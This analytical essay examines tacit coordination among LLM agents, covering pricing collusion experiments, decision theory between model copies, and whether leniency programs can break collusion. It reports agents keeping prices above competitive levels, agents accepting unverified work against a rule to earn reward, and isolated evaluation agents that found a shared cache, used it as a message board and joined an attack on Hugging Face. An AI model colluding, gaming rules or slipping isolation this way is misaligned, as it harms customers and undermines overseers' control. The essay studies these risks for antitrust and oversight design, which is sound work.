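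Agents can coordinate without an agreement in at least three ways. One is to use a focal point, an option that stands out enough that people or agents who cannot communicate tend to choose it. This works when everyone gains from matching and the only difficulty is knowing which option the others will choose.

Sellers have a harder problem because each could gain by undercutting the rest. They may solve it through learned reward and punishment, where each keeps its price high because it has learned that rivals respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices. The petrol stations that match each other's prices within the hour do this, and they don't need to be similar to each other.

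Correlated choice occurs when agents make the same choice because they reason alike, without influencing one another. An agent that expects its near-copies to do whatever it does might keep its price high even in a single round, when no one could later punish it for undercutting.

Each of these mechanisms can fail. Agents miss a focal point if the same option doesn't stand out to all of them. Punishment doesn't deter an agent that ignores the future or whose rivals cannot see its prices. Correlated choice keeps prices high only if the agents' common reasoning favours high prices, and copies of a model may all favour low prices instead.

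### Matching on a focal point

Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they name the same one. Random guesses would match 1% of the time. People do much better because many choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea of focal points to explain this.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 LLMs on questions from an earlier experiment with around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered a choice of Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night or Wednesday evening. Each question had three versions, in which participants had to pick any option they liked, guess what a partner had picked, or coordinate with a partner who was also trying to match them. Each city had 14 questions, and the researchers ran each one 90 times, shuffling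 the order of the options.

They measured agreement with the coordination index, the probability that two participants drawn at random chose the same option. If n participants answer and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

Suppose eight of ten agents choose the same option from a list of five, and the other two both choose another. The index is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1)/(10 × 9) = 58/90, or 0.644. Random choices would give about 0.2. Multiplying the index by the number of options makes it comparable between questions with longer and shorter lists. This normalised index is 3.22 here, where random choice would score about 1 and perfect agreement would score 5.

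The index measures how often pairs match, so it can make a large group look more united than it is. If each of ten agents independently has an 80% chance of choosing the popular option, any given pair matches 68% of the time, but all ten match only about 11% of the time.

The table gives the normalised index for the human participants and for groups of large models from two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

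| | Humans | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Groups that mixed several model families did worse. They still beat humans at picking and matched them in Amsterdam, but humans were clearly better in Nottingham at guessing and coordinating. Aharon and colleagues found that using a single family raised agreement substantially because the answers varied less. They write that humans still led single-family groups in Nottingham, but the paper's figures put the Llama models ahead.

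The "pick" results are the most direct measure of a shared disposition, since nobody gained by matching. People's tastes varied so much that their answers were almost random, while the models agreed about as often as people who were trying to match. Asking for coordination helped people much more than it helped the models. In Nottingham, it raised the human score from 1.20 to 2.18 and the Llama score only from 2.21 to 2.50.

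Models did badly when the obvious answer depended on ordinary human experience. Given a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, people who had to coordinate chose money overwhelmingly and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when they picked without trying to coordinate. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

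Raising the reasoning level of OpenAI's GPT-oss models left coordination unchanged or made it worse. The larger model often produced a long argument and then chose the first option in the list. Choosing the first option works only if both agents see the list in the same order, as copies with identical prompts would, but the researchers had shuffled it.

Scores improved much more when the researchers told each model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham, and both model families then outscored the humans. An operator's instructions can therefore change what stands out to an agent, and agents whose operators write different prompts may lose a focal point they would otherwise share.

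Another of the games is closer to how a cartel divides up customers. Two players each assign every disc on a board to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, its new owner gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Each player wants more discs, but claiming too many risks disagreement and the penalty that comes with it. Aharon and colleagues matched GPT-oss-120B against recorded human choices and found that it behaved much like a simple strategy that gives each disc to the nearest player. Together, the model and the human earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two humans. So at least one model can divide things with a stranger without discussion, provided the board suggests a division.

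Models have done worse in other tests of coordination. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, built very simple games for agents that had never met and found that even leading models struggled, largely because they reasoned poorly about what their partner believed. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, report that the same research found that agents coordinated well with copies of their own model and poorly with other models. This fits the advantage that single-family groups had on the Nottingham and Amsterdam questions.

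### Reward and punishment in pricing experiments

The early evidence on pricing comes from Q-learning, a method in which a program estimates how profitable each price is in each situation and improves its estimates by trial and error. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that two such programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts, even though they could communicate only through their prices. Harrington's two managers bought simple programs of this kind.

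LLMs don't need that long period of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish and colleagues (2024) gave LLM agents a similar pricing task, and the agents also settled on prices above the competitive level. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that changing the wording of the instructions changed how high prices went, but prices stayed above the competitive level.

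Both studies mostly used identical or nearly identical agents. Keppo and colleagues tested whether the high prices would persist despite the differences between real firms. Their sellers ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. In each period, an agent received its costs, instructions on how much weight to give future profits, its own last pricing plan and up to 100 periods of market history. It did not receive the formula linking prices to sales. The researchers ran each set-up ten times, stopping when prices had stayed close together for 100 periods or after 1,000 periods in total.

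With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the most profitable joint price was about $1.92. Two patient agents, which valued next period's profit at 95% of today's, settled at $1.80 on average. The table shows how far prices were above $1.47 in each version.

| Sellers | Price above $1.47 |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents that value only current profit | about 0% |
| One patient agent and one that values only current profit | 10% |
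| Two patient agents, one without its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents on models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The agents with unequal patience ran on the same model, but the difference in their instructions was enough to halve the price increase. Agents on models of different sizes raised prices almost as much as identical agents, though they took more than twice as long. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed. For pricing, then, having similar goals and information seems to matter more than running on exactly the same model.

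Keppo and colleagues' theory explains why information matters. Let α and η again be a firm's profits from competing and from undercutting, as multiples of its collusive profit. If its rival notices a cut only with probability ρ, the firm keeps its price high when

δ ≥ (η − 1) / [η − 1 + ρ(1 − α)].

When ρ = 1, this is the original condition. If η is 1.5 and α is 0.5, the firm must value next period's profit at least half as much as today's when its rival always notices, and at least two-thirds as much when the rival notices half the time.

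The results for larger groups are harder to interpret because the table compares every price with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price should be lower with more sellers. Under the study's demand formula, each seller's competitive markup is 0.25/(1 − s), where s is the share of potential customers who buy from it. If the other settings stayed the same, the competitive price with five sellers would be about $1.31. Their average price of $1.51 would then be about 15% above the competitive price, rather than the 3% found by comparing it with the two-seller price. Coordination still weakened as the group grew. The average price with five sellers was about a quarter of the way from the competitive price to the most profitable joint price, compared with almost three-quarters of the way with two. The five-seller prices had also not settled by the end of the experiment.

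When Keppo and colleagues had an LLM compete with a Q-learning program, the two never settled on a stable price, and prices ended 2% to 8% above $1.47. Coordination may therefore be harder in a market with different kinds of pricing software, though prices 8% above $1.47 are no better for customers than the outcome with unequal data.

### Whether anyone punishes a price cut

High prices alone do not show that agents have learned to reward and punish each other, because the agents might be bad at finding the competitive price. Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in how each agent's price responded to its rival's earlier price, and in what the agents wrote. Keppo and colleagues quote agents that said they set their prices to avoid a price war. But a seller that cares only about today's profit also lowers its price somewhat when a rival does, and an agent's written reasons may not drive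 its choices.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether agents punish a rival's price cut. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compared the rival's next moves in the two versions. If both agents were charging 1.81, for instance, the forced cut might take one of them to 1.63. A seller interested only in current profit would respond by cutting its own price by roughly 30% to 45% as much. Tran and Yu counted a response as punishment if the rival's cut was clearly larger than this and left the agent that had been forced to cut worse off.

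Q-learning programs passed this test by answering a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, which confirmed Calvano and colleagues' finding. LLM agents that acted on instructions alone rarely punished price cuts. Of the nine that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 did. It matched a 10% cut in full, yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars but did not start any.

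Tran and Yu also trained small LLMs in the pricing game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The results depended on the opponent the agent faced in training:

- Agents that trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup close to the competitive level and ignored their rivals.
- Agents that trained against a rival that always copied their last price learned to keep prices high. When two copies of such an agent then met, they charged twice their costs and earned about 50% more than competitive sellers. Neither reacted when the other cut its price, so cutting would have paid.
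- Agents that trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. Two copies of one such agent also charged twice their costs and earned almost exactly the same profits, but here a 10% cut met a full response and lost money.

The agents that ignored each other's price cuts kept their price high through a shared disposition. Each had learned not to undercut because its training opponent would have copied the cut, and it kept the habit after that threat was gone. The high price required neither punishment nor reasoning about the other agent. But a seller willing to experiment could easily have broken it, because the other would not have responded to a cut.

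The agents that matched price cuts were not very reliable at deterring them either. Only four of nine training runs produced pairs that made a 10% cut unprofitable, two of them narrowly. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. None of the LLMs learned on its own to start the costly price war that would have stopped the undercutting rival, because they almost never tried it.

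Tran and Yu's results weaken the earlier evidence of punishment but do not overturn it. They found that an agent that valued only current profit, and so had no reason to punish anyone, produced the statistical pattern Fish and colleagues had reported. But Tran and Yu did not retest GPT-4, one of the models in the original study, and the models they trained were tiny by current standards. They warn against reading their work as proof that LLM agents cannot collude.

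### Copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Correlated choice comes from a long dispute in philosophy about how to act when someone else is likely to make the same choice. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) describes two prisoners in separate rooms. Each can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if the other leaves theirs. The table shows what one prisoner gets.

| | The other leaves the $1,000 | The other takes the $1,000 |
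|---|---|---|
| **You leave it** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take it** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking the money brings a prisoner an extra $1,000, whatever the other prisoner does. But if both take it, each ends up with $1,000 instead of the $1 million each would get if neither did. Two sellers who set prices only once have the same problem, since each does better by undercutting the other, but both do worse if both undercut.

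Suppose that the other prisoner is a perfect psychological twin, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). The two will choose alike, so each gets $1 million if they leave the money or $1,000 if they take it. That seems a good reason to leave it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Under evidential decision theory, people should also leave the money, because they should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome.

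Leaving the money can be the better choice even if the twin matches your choice only slightly more often than chance. Let x be the probability that the twin chooses as you do. Leaving the money is worth 1,000,000x on average, and taking it is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − x). Lewis showed that leaving it is better when x is above 0.5005. The threshold is close to one half because the million is much larger than the thousand.

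Lewis nevertheless thought it rational to take the money "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", because your choice cannot change what the other prisoner does. Whether or not you get the million, you are $1,000 richer if you take the money. This is the position of causal decision theory, which counts only an action's effects. On this view, the fact that people who leave the money usually end up rich is not a reason to leave it.

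Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the twins follow a single course of reasoning, so its conclusion determines what both of them do. A causal decision theorist can accept that the twins will match and still deny that either one controls the other's choice. Kundu and colleagues think the argument for cooperating suits AI agents much better than people, because two agents may use the same model to decide. Sharing a model makes the correlation between their choices more credible, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should act on that correlation.

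Kundu and colleagues also offer a way to calculate how much similarity cooperation needs. Let b be the probability that, if one firm decided to undercut, its rival would decide the same. In the notation for pricing, a firm that takes this into account keeps its price high if

1 ≥ bα + (1 − b)η, which is the same as b ≥ (η − 1)/(η − α).

This threshold is the same as the one for patience in the original cartel model, except that similarity replaces the weight on next period's profit. Undercutting lowers later profits in a repeated market, while between similar agents in a single round it is evidence that the rival is undercutting too. If η is 1.5 and α is 0.5, a 50% chance that the rival would do the same is enough to deter undercutting. A causal decision theorist would always undercut, setting b to zero because one firm's decision does not cause the other's.

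Agents need to be much more similar to coordinate in larger groups. If each partner independently has a 95% chance of following an agent's change of plan, the chance that nine partners all follow is only 63%.

### What LLMs do when told they are similar

Kundu and colleagues had nine LLMs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Two copies of any of those eight models would almost always have made the same choice and earned the worst joint result. A shared disposition makes agents act alike, but it can just as well lead them to undercut each other. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, so two copies of it would often have made different choices.

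The researchers then told each model that it and the other player had a similarity score between 0% and 100%. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason like a causal decision theorist. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then less often as the score rose, and always defected at 100%. Each figure is based on only ten answers, but chance is unlikely to explain a change from never cooperating to always cooperating.

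Most of the models that cooperated gave selfish reasons. They expected the other player to match them, so they thought cooperating would earn them more. The same reasoning could stop near-copies from racing to accept a leniency offer.

In these first tests, however, the scores did not measure anything. The models responded to a claim of similarity, and some cooperated even when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. In later tests, Gemini and Claude models responded to random scores. Such agents might cooperate with a stranger that merely claimed to be like them, or defect against a copy of themselves because nobody had told them it was one. Kundu and colleagues also found that cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, and that some models cooperated less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities.

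The tendency could grow as models improve. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory. However, a model that favours the theory when answering questions may not act on it in a market.

### Coordination through a shared store

Agents can also pass information to each other without exchanging messages or making an agreement. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared store where they could save intermediate results. The instructions never mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each had half of a problem. In one case, one agent could add the digits of 861298 to get 34, and the other could add the digits of 659838 to get 39. Each had to submit the product, 1,326, which neither could calculate alone.

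Both agents saved their own result, checked the store again, found the missing number and submitted 1,326. GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in all 50 runs of the main experiment, and both agents got the right answer in 48. When the researchers gave each agent a private store instead, the pair never succeeded in 50 runs, and a second researcher who rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol got the same result.

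This depended on an ordinary sentence in the instructions that told agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Removing it cut the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry from 50 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 read other agents' entries in every valid run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. The better models in a company's range were not consistently more likely to read them.

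The store held the agents' entries, and the experimenters' logs recorded who had written and read them. Such logs are hard evidence that information passed between agents, but they would not prove an agreement, because no agent proposed anything to another. The entries carried no names, so the agents may not even have realised that someone else had written the numbers. Abrahamsson and colleagues say they measured whether agents used each other's results, not whether any agent intended to communicate.

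### Outside the laboratory

None of these experiments measures how often deployed agents coordinate. Keppo and colleagues used simulations because firms had only recently started using LLMs to set prices, so there was little public data. Their simulated sellers only set prices, in a stable market with identical products and costs. In a real market, demand shifts, competitors come and go, and a manager may overrule the agent. Some of these differences would make coordination harder, but real firms might also give their agents better models, longer memories or more data about rivals. The rise in margins at German petrol stations that used pricing software suggests that the problem is not confined to simulations, though that software was not an LLM.

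The experiments are even less informative about agents that might cooperate for a purpose other than raising prices, such as hiding each other's mistakes from their human supervisors. A pricing agent makes the same simple choice hundreds of times and soon sees the result. Agents hiding a mistake might have only one chance, might each have to do something different, and might never find out whether the others had cooperated. An outsider would also have no obvious benchmark, like the competitive price, for measuring what the agents had done.

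Agents still struggle to coordinate on long, varied tasks, even when they are openly on the same team. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested teams of identical models in a simulated world where they could communicate. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 17.5% on coordination at the hardest level. This is evidence against assuming that a shared model is enough for a complicated joint plan.

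At least one large case has occurred outside such tests. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI evaluations that were supposed to be isolated from one another discovered that they shared a software cache and turned part of it into a message board. Abrahamsson and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case did not involve prices, but the agents coordinated by writing to each other, much as members of a cartel do. It is unknown whether they could have organised the attack without the board.

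## Does a leniency offer fail against agents with shared dispositions?

Agents that have to write to each other leave records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for example, drew on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. Agents that coordinate only because they behave alike might leave no such records. Tripathi and Raghuvansh argue in *The Damocles Sword Hanging Over Collusion by Code* that leniency programs are ineffective against pricing algorithms that have taught themselves to collude. They think such collusion is relatively stable because no people take part, and that it leaves no direct or indirect evidence.

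For agents with a shared disposition, the argument would go roughly as follows. The steps are a reconstruction, not Tripathi and Raghuvansh's own wording.

1. A leniency offer works by buying evidence from a participant.
2. That evidence concerns an agreement.
3. Agents with a shared disposition can coordinate without an agreement.
4. A defector among them therefore has nothing to sell.
5. The offer therefore fails.

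The argument is only about evidence. It leaves out whether the agents would race each other to hand over any evidence they had, which is the harder problem for a leniency offer.

### When a report proves little

Step 1 holds up fairly well. In the two-firm example, joint silence was worth 10 to each firm and reporting alone was worth 0. If e is the probability that a report leads to the other firm's conviction and q is the chance that the other firm reports, silence is worth 10(1 − q) − 100eq and reporting is worth −50eq. A firm should therefore report when

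q > 10/(10 + 50e).

| Value of e | Payoff to the firm left behind | Payoff to each if both report | Reporting is better when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −90 | −45 | 18% |
| 0.5 | −50 | −25 | 29% |
| 0.2 | −20 | −10 | 50% |
| 0.1 | −10 | −5 | 67% |

When e is 0.1, a report does not improve the authority's chances. A firm with no idea what its partner will do (q = 50%) should report if e is above 0.2 and stay silent if it is below. Weak evidence therefore makes silence the safer choice, but a firm that thinks its partner is 80% likely to report should still report, since immunity protects it from the remaining risk.

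An offer can also work when reports add no evidence. If the authority's chance of proving coordination by itself rises from 0.1 to 0.15, joint silence is worth only 5, and the threshold falls from 67% to 40%. An antitrust authority would be reluctant to grant immunity for such reports, but a company that only wants its own agents to stop coordinating might not mind.

### Reporting something other than an agreement

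Step 2 comes from cartel law and doesn't necessarily hold for a company that runs its own agents. If the company forbids tacit coordination, a useful report could describe an agent's instructions, the contents of its memory, or how it would respond to a price cut.

Regulators could also widen what counts as evidence. Tripathi and Raghuvansh suggest that a firm that fails to audit its self-learning software should be presumed to know about any collusion by that software, unless the firm can show otherwise. An employee could then report a missed audit without knowing of any agreement. They also recommend pricing programs whose logic people can read, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that algorithmic collusion leaves no evidence.

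A leniency scheme can also reward reports of collusion that hasn't happened yet. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed a leniency-style scheme for robots and other agents that share physical tasks. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. A colluder that reports a plan before the group carries it out can win the other colluders' deposits, but it has to put down a second deposit. The system's manager then watches the accused agents. The reporter collects its reward if they behave as the report predicted and loses the second deposit if they don't.

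Liu and colleagues assume that the colluders have a plan to report. The same check would also work for an agent that has no plan to reveal but can predict, for example, that its copies will match any 10% price cut within one period. The manager could test the prediction by cutting one seller's price. The accused agents could make the prediction fail only by not matching the cut, which would remove the threat that kept prices high.

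This would also ease a worry about reports from AI agents that Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) raise in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. A human informant can hand over emails, but an agent might offer only an opaque summary or a claim about probabilities, and checking false reports could overwhelm the system. A prediction about behaviour is easier to check than a claim about what another agent was thinking.

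### Coordination that nobody proposed

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) offers some evidence for step 3. Two agents running on the same model each checked a piece of code for bugs, then judged whether the other had done its check correctly. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only based on the complete log. The agents could exchange only a few short messages, which were never long enough to hold the log, so they should have rejected the work every time. But accepting usually earned more points, because the reward depended on whether a verdict was correct, not on whether it followed the rules. Cahyono counted a pair as colluding when both agents accepted.

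Cahyono followed 45 pairs of agents after they had started colluding, 15 for each of three models. Only nine pairs had begun with an explicit agreement. In the other 36, including every pair running on GPT-6-Luna, the agents had come to ignore the rule without agreeing to do so. The agents exchanged messages about their work throughout, but most had no agreement to report.

The agents still had evidence to give. In a small follow-up, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents from ten colluding pairs whether the other agent's complete log had arrived. If an agent answered no, the other agent lost 10 points and the speaker gained nothing. All 60 answers were truthful, although the agents had accepted the other's work in 50 of the 60 corresponding verdicts. An agent that accepts the work and then admits that the complete log never arrived shows that it broke the rule. So step 4 does not follow from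 step 3, and these agents gave evidence without a leniency offer.

That result comes from one model answering a yes-or-no question about a plain fact, and the auditor had to know what to ask. An agent asked why its prices are high might be unable to identify the reason.

The agents' memories also held evidence. One agent running on Gemini, newly paired with a colluder, wrote in its private notes that it had adapted to the message limit rather than "dogmatically rejecting" the other's work. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair. Deleting only the chat, the private notes or the reasons for earlier verdicts usually didn't end it, so more than one part of the memory seems to have held traces of the collusion. An operator that kept and read these memories could learn much about the coordination without any agent's help.

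### What a copy knows about itself

A member of a cartel can describe what its partners said and did, but it can only guess at what they would do in a new situation. By contrast, if an AI agent's confession accurately describes its own disposition, it also describes the disposition of every copy with the same instructions and memory, including copies the agent has never dealt with.

Models' predictions of their own behaviour can be inaccurate. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in nine evaluations and compared the predictions with their actual behaviour. The correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be none. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour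 at least as well as its own answers did. An authority would have little reason to offer a colluder leniency for a confession if it could learn as much from a model uninvolved in the case.

Blandfort also found that models understated harmful behaviour when the question was about themselves. The more advanced models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge. A leniency offer might offset the understatement by rewarding an agent for confessing, but it could equally reward a false confession.

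Other research is a little more encouraging. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can report accurately on their own internal states, but do so inconsistently. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were trained to have randomly chosen preferences. The trained models could report these preferences, which untrained models could not guess from common sense about what people like. Agents might likewise be able to report a disposition to keep prices high, if it came from an accident of training that an outsider would not think of.

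*Can LLMs Introspect?* is nevertheless sceptical that such reports involve introspection, since the training may have stored the preferences as facts that the model could recall. In the tests it examined directly, a simple statistical classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model. The first objection hardly matters for a leniency offer, because an authority wants an accurate report and need not care how the agent arrived at it. The second matters more, because an authority that can predict the agent's answers from the question alone has no reason to offer leniency for them.

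An operator could instead train agents to describe themselves. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) takes this approach to behaviours that models learned in training, because models without such practice report them unreliably. Blandfort is more cautious, having found that training a model on its own record improved only narrow predictions and changed the behaviour it was predicting. If the method works, though, it weakens the case for leniency, because an operator that can train its agents to report does not have to reward them for reporting.

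### Testing a copy without asking it

The operator may not need a report, because it can duplicate an agent and see how the duplicate responds to a rival's price cut, much as Tran and Yu did. If all the agents are copies, testing one shows how the others would respond. This is a serious objection to using leniency on AI agents, because a promise of immunity is a roundabout way to get information that the operator already has access to.

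But the duplicate has to include the agent's memory. Cahyono replaced one agent in each colluding pair with a fresh copy of the same model and stopped the rewards. The agents that kept their memory still accepted unverified work in 73% of verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini, while the fresh copies never did. An inspector who tested only fresh copies would have concluded that all three models followed the rule.

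The test also has to include a situation in which the agents coordinate. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of copies coordinates in only one market situation out of 10,000. An inspector who tries 1,000 situations at random has roughly a 10% chance of finding it. An agent that could name the situation would reduce the search to a single test. The agent's report would not be proof, but the authority could check it by running that test, even if the copies had never made an agreement.

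A report would be especially useful if the agents behaved well whenever they detected a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, because an agent might be able to tell the inspector which features reveal the test. This is probably the best case for offering a copy leniency in exchange for information, but the agent would have to know when and why it behaves differently. Blandfort's results suggest that many current models could not explain this.

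### Copies that always choose alike

Now suppose the evidence is as good as in the original example, with e at 0.9, but the two players are copies that always make the same choice. Either could convict the other, but two of the four outcomes are now impossible because they require one player to report while the other stays silent.

| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 10, 10 | cannot happen |
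| **A reports** | cannot happen | −45, −45 |

A copy that understands this compares 10 with −45 and stays silent. It has no hope of being the only one to report and no fear that the other will report alone. Stronger evidence makes matters worse for the authority. In the ordinary game, it makes each firm more afraid of its partner, but between perfect copies it only increases the loss from confessing. When both copies report, each loses 50 if a report makes conviction certain and only 5 if it adds nothing.

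Silence can be the better choice even if the agents don't match perfectly. Let x be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. Silence is worth 10x − 90(1 − x) and reporting is worth −45x, so silence is better when x is above 90/145, or about 62%. In a group of ten, if each of the other nine matches independently with probability x and only one reporter gets immunity, the threshold is about 79%. Cahyono's fresh copies would not have come close to matching that often when the rewards stopped, since they consistently rejected work while their partners often accepted it.

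These calculations assume that an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do. A causal decision theorist rejects that reasoning, but it has less reason to defect in the leniency game than in Lewis's prisoner's dilemma. In Lewis's game, a prisoner is better off taking the $1,000 whatever the other prisoner does, whereas in the leniency game reporting is better only if the other player is likely enough to report too. So a causal decision theorist that expects its copy to stay silent will also stay silent.

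However, it may not reach that expectation. If it leans towards reporting and knows that its copy leans the same way, it should expect its copy to report, and therefore report too. Copies that reason like this could settle on either reporting or silence. If they shared a tendency to be suspicious, they would all confess at once, which is the opposite of what step 5 predicts.

Kundu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a leniency offer's success depends largely on whether the agents are told they are similar. However, the models in those experiments played a prisoner's dilemma and had no accomplice to report.

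Liu and colleagues come closer to testing leniency itself. They simulated ten agents that could collude to take the best tasks or get in each other's way, and varied the size of the deposit. Without a deposit, the agents always colluded. With randomness set to zero, Gemini agents stopped colluding completely at a deposit of 1,000, ten times the payment for a task, and DeepSeek agents stopped at 2,000. Results are reported separately for each model, so the colluding agents presumably all ran on the same model, and the scheme still worked. If the agents did not know they were copies, this fits the results of Kundu and colleagues.

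The deposit may have mattered more than the reward for informing. With a deposit of 500, removing the reward raised collusion among GPT agents from 53% to 67%, but collusion was 100% without any deposit. Some agents may have stayed honest simply to protect their money.

Copies that did expect to act alike could defeat the scheme. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that reporting beats colluding once the deposit is large enough, but they treat each agent as independent. Only the first valid report earns a reward, which consists of the other colluders' deposits. If n copies all report, one gains n − 1 deposits and each of the others loses one, so the average gain is zero however large the deposit. Successful collusion earns each copy more than honest work would, so the copies would do better to keep quiet.

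### What it would cost to make copies report

An authority could still get a report from perfect copies by making joint reporting worth more than joint silence. It would have to pay every reporter more than 10 on top of immunity, since immunity alone is worth 0 to each and silence is worth 10. With two copies, the payments would total more than 20. The authority would also give up the fine on the second reporter, which would have brought in 90 on average under the ordinary offer. With a thousand copies, the payments alone would exceed 10,000.

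The loss of deterrence could do more harm than the payments. Copies that foresee the offer can collude for a while, then report together and collect the payments without any of them being punished. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect leniency rewards, and copies with an offer like this one would not need to take turns. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by paying nothing once the collusion has caused damage. That might work for robots planning to block a corridor, but price collusion causes damage from the first sale above the competitive price. To be paid, an agent would have to report the coordination before earning anything from it.

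Making silence less attractive would be cheaper than paying agents to report. If the fine were above 200, joint silence would be worth less than 0, and immunity for every reporter would be enough without any payment. Raising the authority's chance of conviction without a report above 20% would have the same effect. The usual rule, which gives immunity only to the first reporter, suits copies badly because each must expect a good chance of coming second. With the fine at 100, copies under that rule would stay silent until the authority had a 65% chance of winning without their help.

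The authority could also make the offer to only one copy, much as Harrington suggested approaching cartel members privately. The other copy would then have no decision to make, so it could not mirror the first copy's choice. Immunity plus a payment of 11 would be better than the 10 from silence, and the authority could still fine the other copy. This would work on an agent that considers only its own future payoff, but not on one that follows whichever policy would have been best before anyone knew which copy would get the offer. That policy is to refuse, because accepting gives the two copies an average of (11 − 90)/2 = −39.5, compared with 10 for refusing.

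An operator could also replace some of the copies with agents running on other models. Agents in a mixed group would have less reason to assume that they will all report or all stay silent. Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing models, but because agents built on the same model are more likely to settle on the same focal point.

All of these offers depend on the agent caring about its own payoff in particular. If copies of a model care about their combined payoff, the ordinary offer gives them no reason to report. Their total is 20 when both stay silent and −90 when either or both report, because immunity for one copy leaves the other with the fine. Selfish agents would be easier to divide, and most of the models that cooperated in Kundu and colleagues' experiments gave selfish reasons.

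It is also unclear what would serve as a fine. Idowu and colleagues suggest lower rewards, the loss of tools or exclusion from valuable work. But people can copy, reset or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost, so the agent may no longer exist when the penalty is due, or its successor may start with a clean record. An agent that expects to escape punishment this way has little reason to seek immunity.

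Agents may not respond much even to penalties imposed while they are running. When Cahyono deducted 10 points for every unverified acceptance without explaining why, the share of episodes with collusion fell from 83% to 66% for GPT-6-Luna and from 100% to 98% for Gemini, and stayed at 100% for DeepSeek. Adding a message that named the violation cut the rate to 19% for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini. An agent that barely reacts to a penalty will presumably not give up much to avoid one, which would weaken a leniency offer whether or not the agent's partners were copies of it.

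### Is tacit coordination easier to break?

Idowu and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion to Tripathi and Raghuvansh. They describe leniency for AI agents as "particularly effective against tacit collusion", because each agent has to keep reconsidering whether another might report it to secure the reward. But they also warn that agents whose coordination emerges from training may have no internal state that corresponds to knowing about it, and they ask how such an agent could choose to report.

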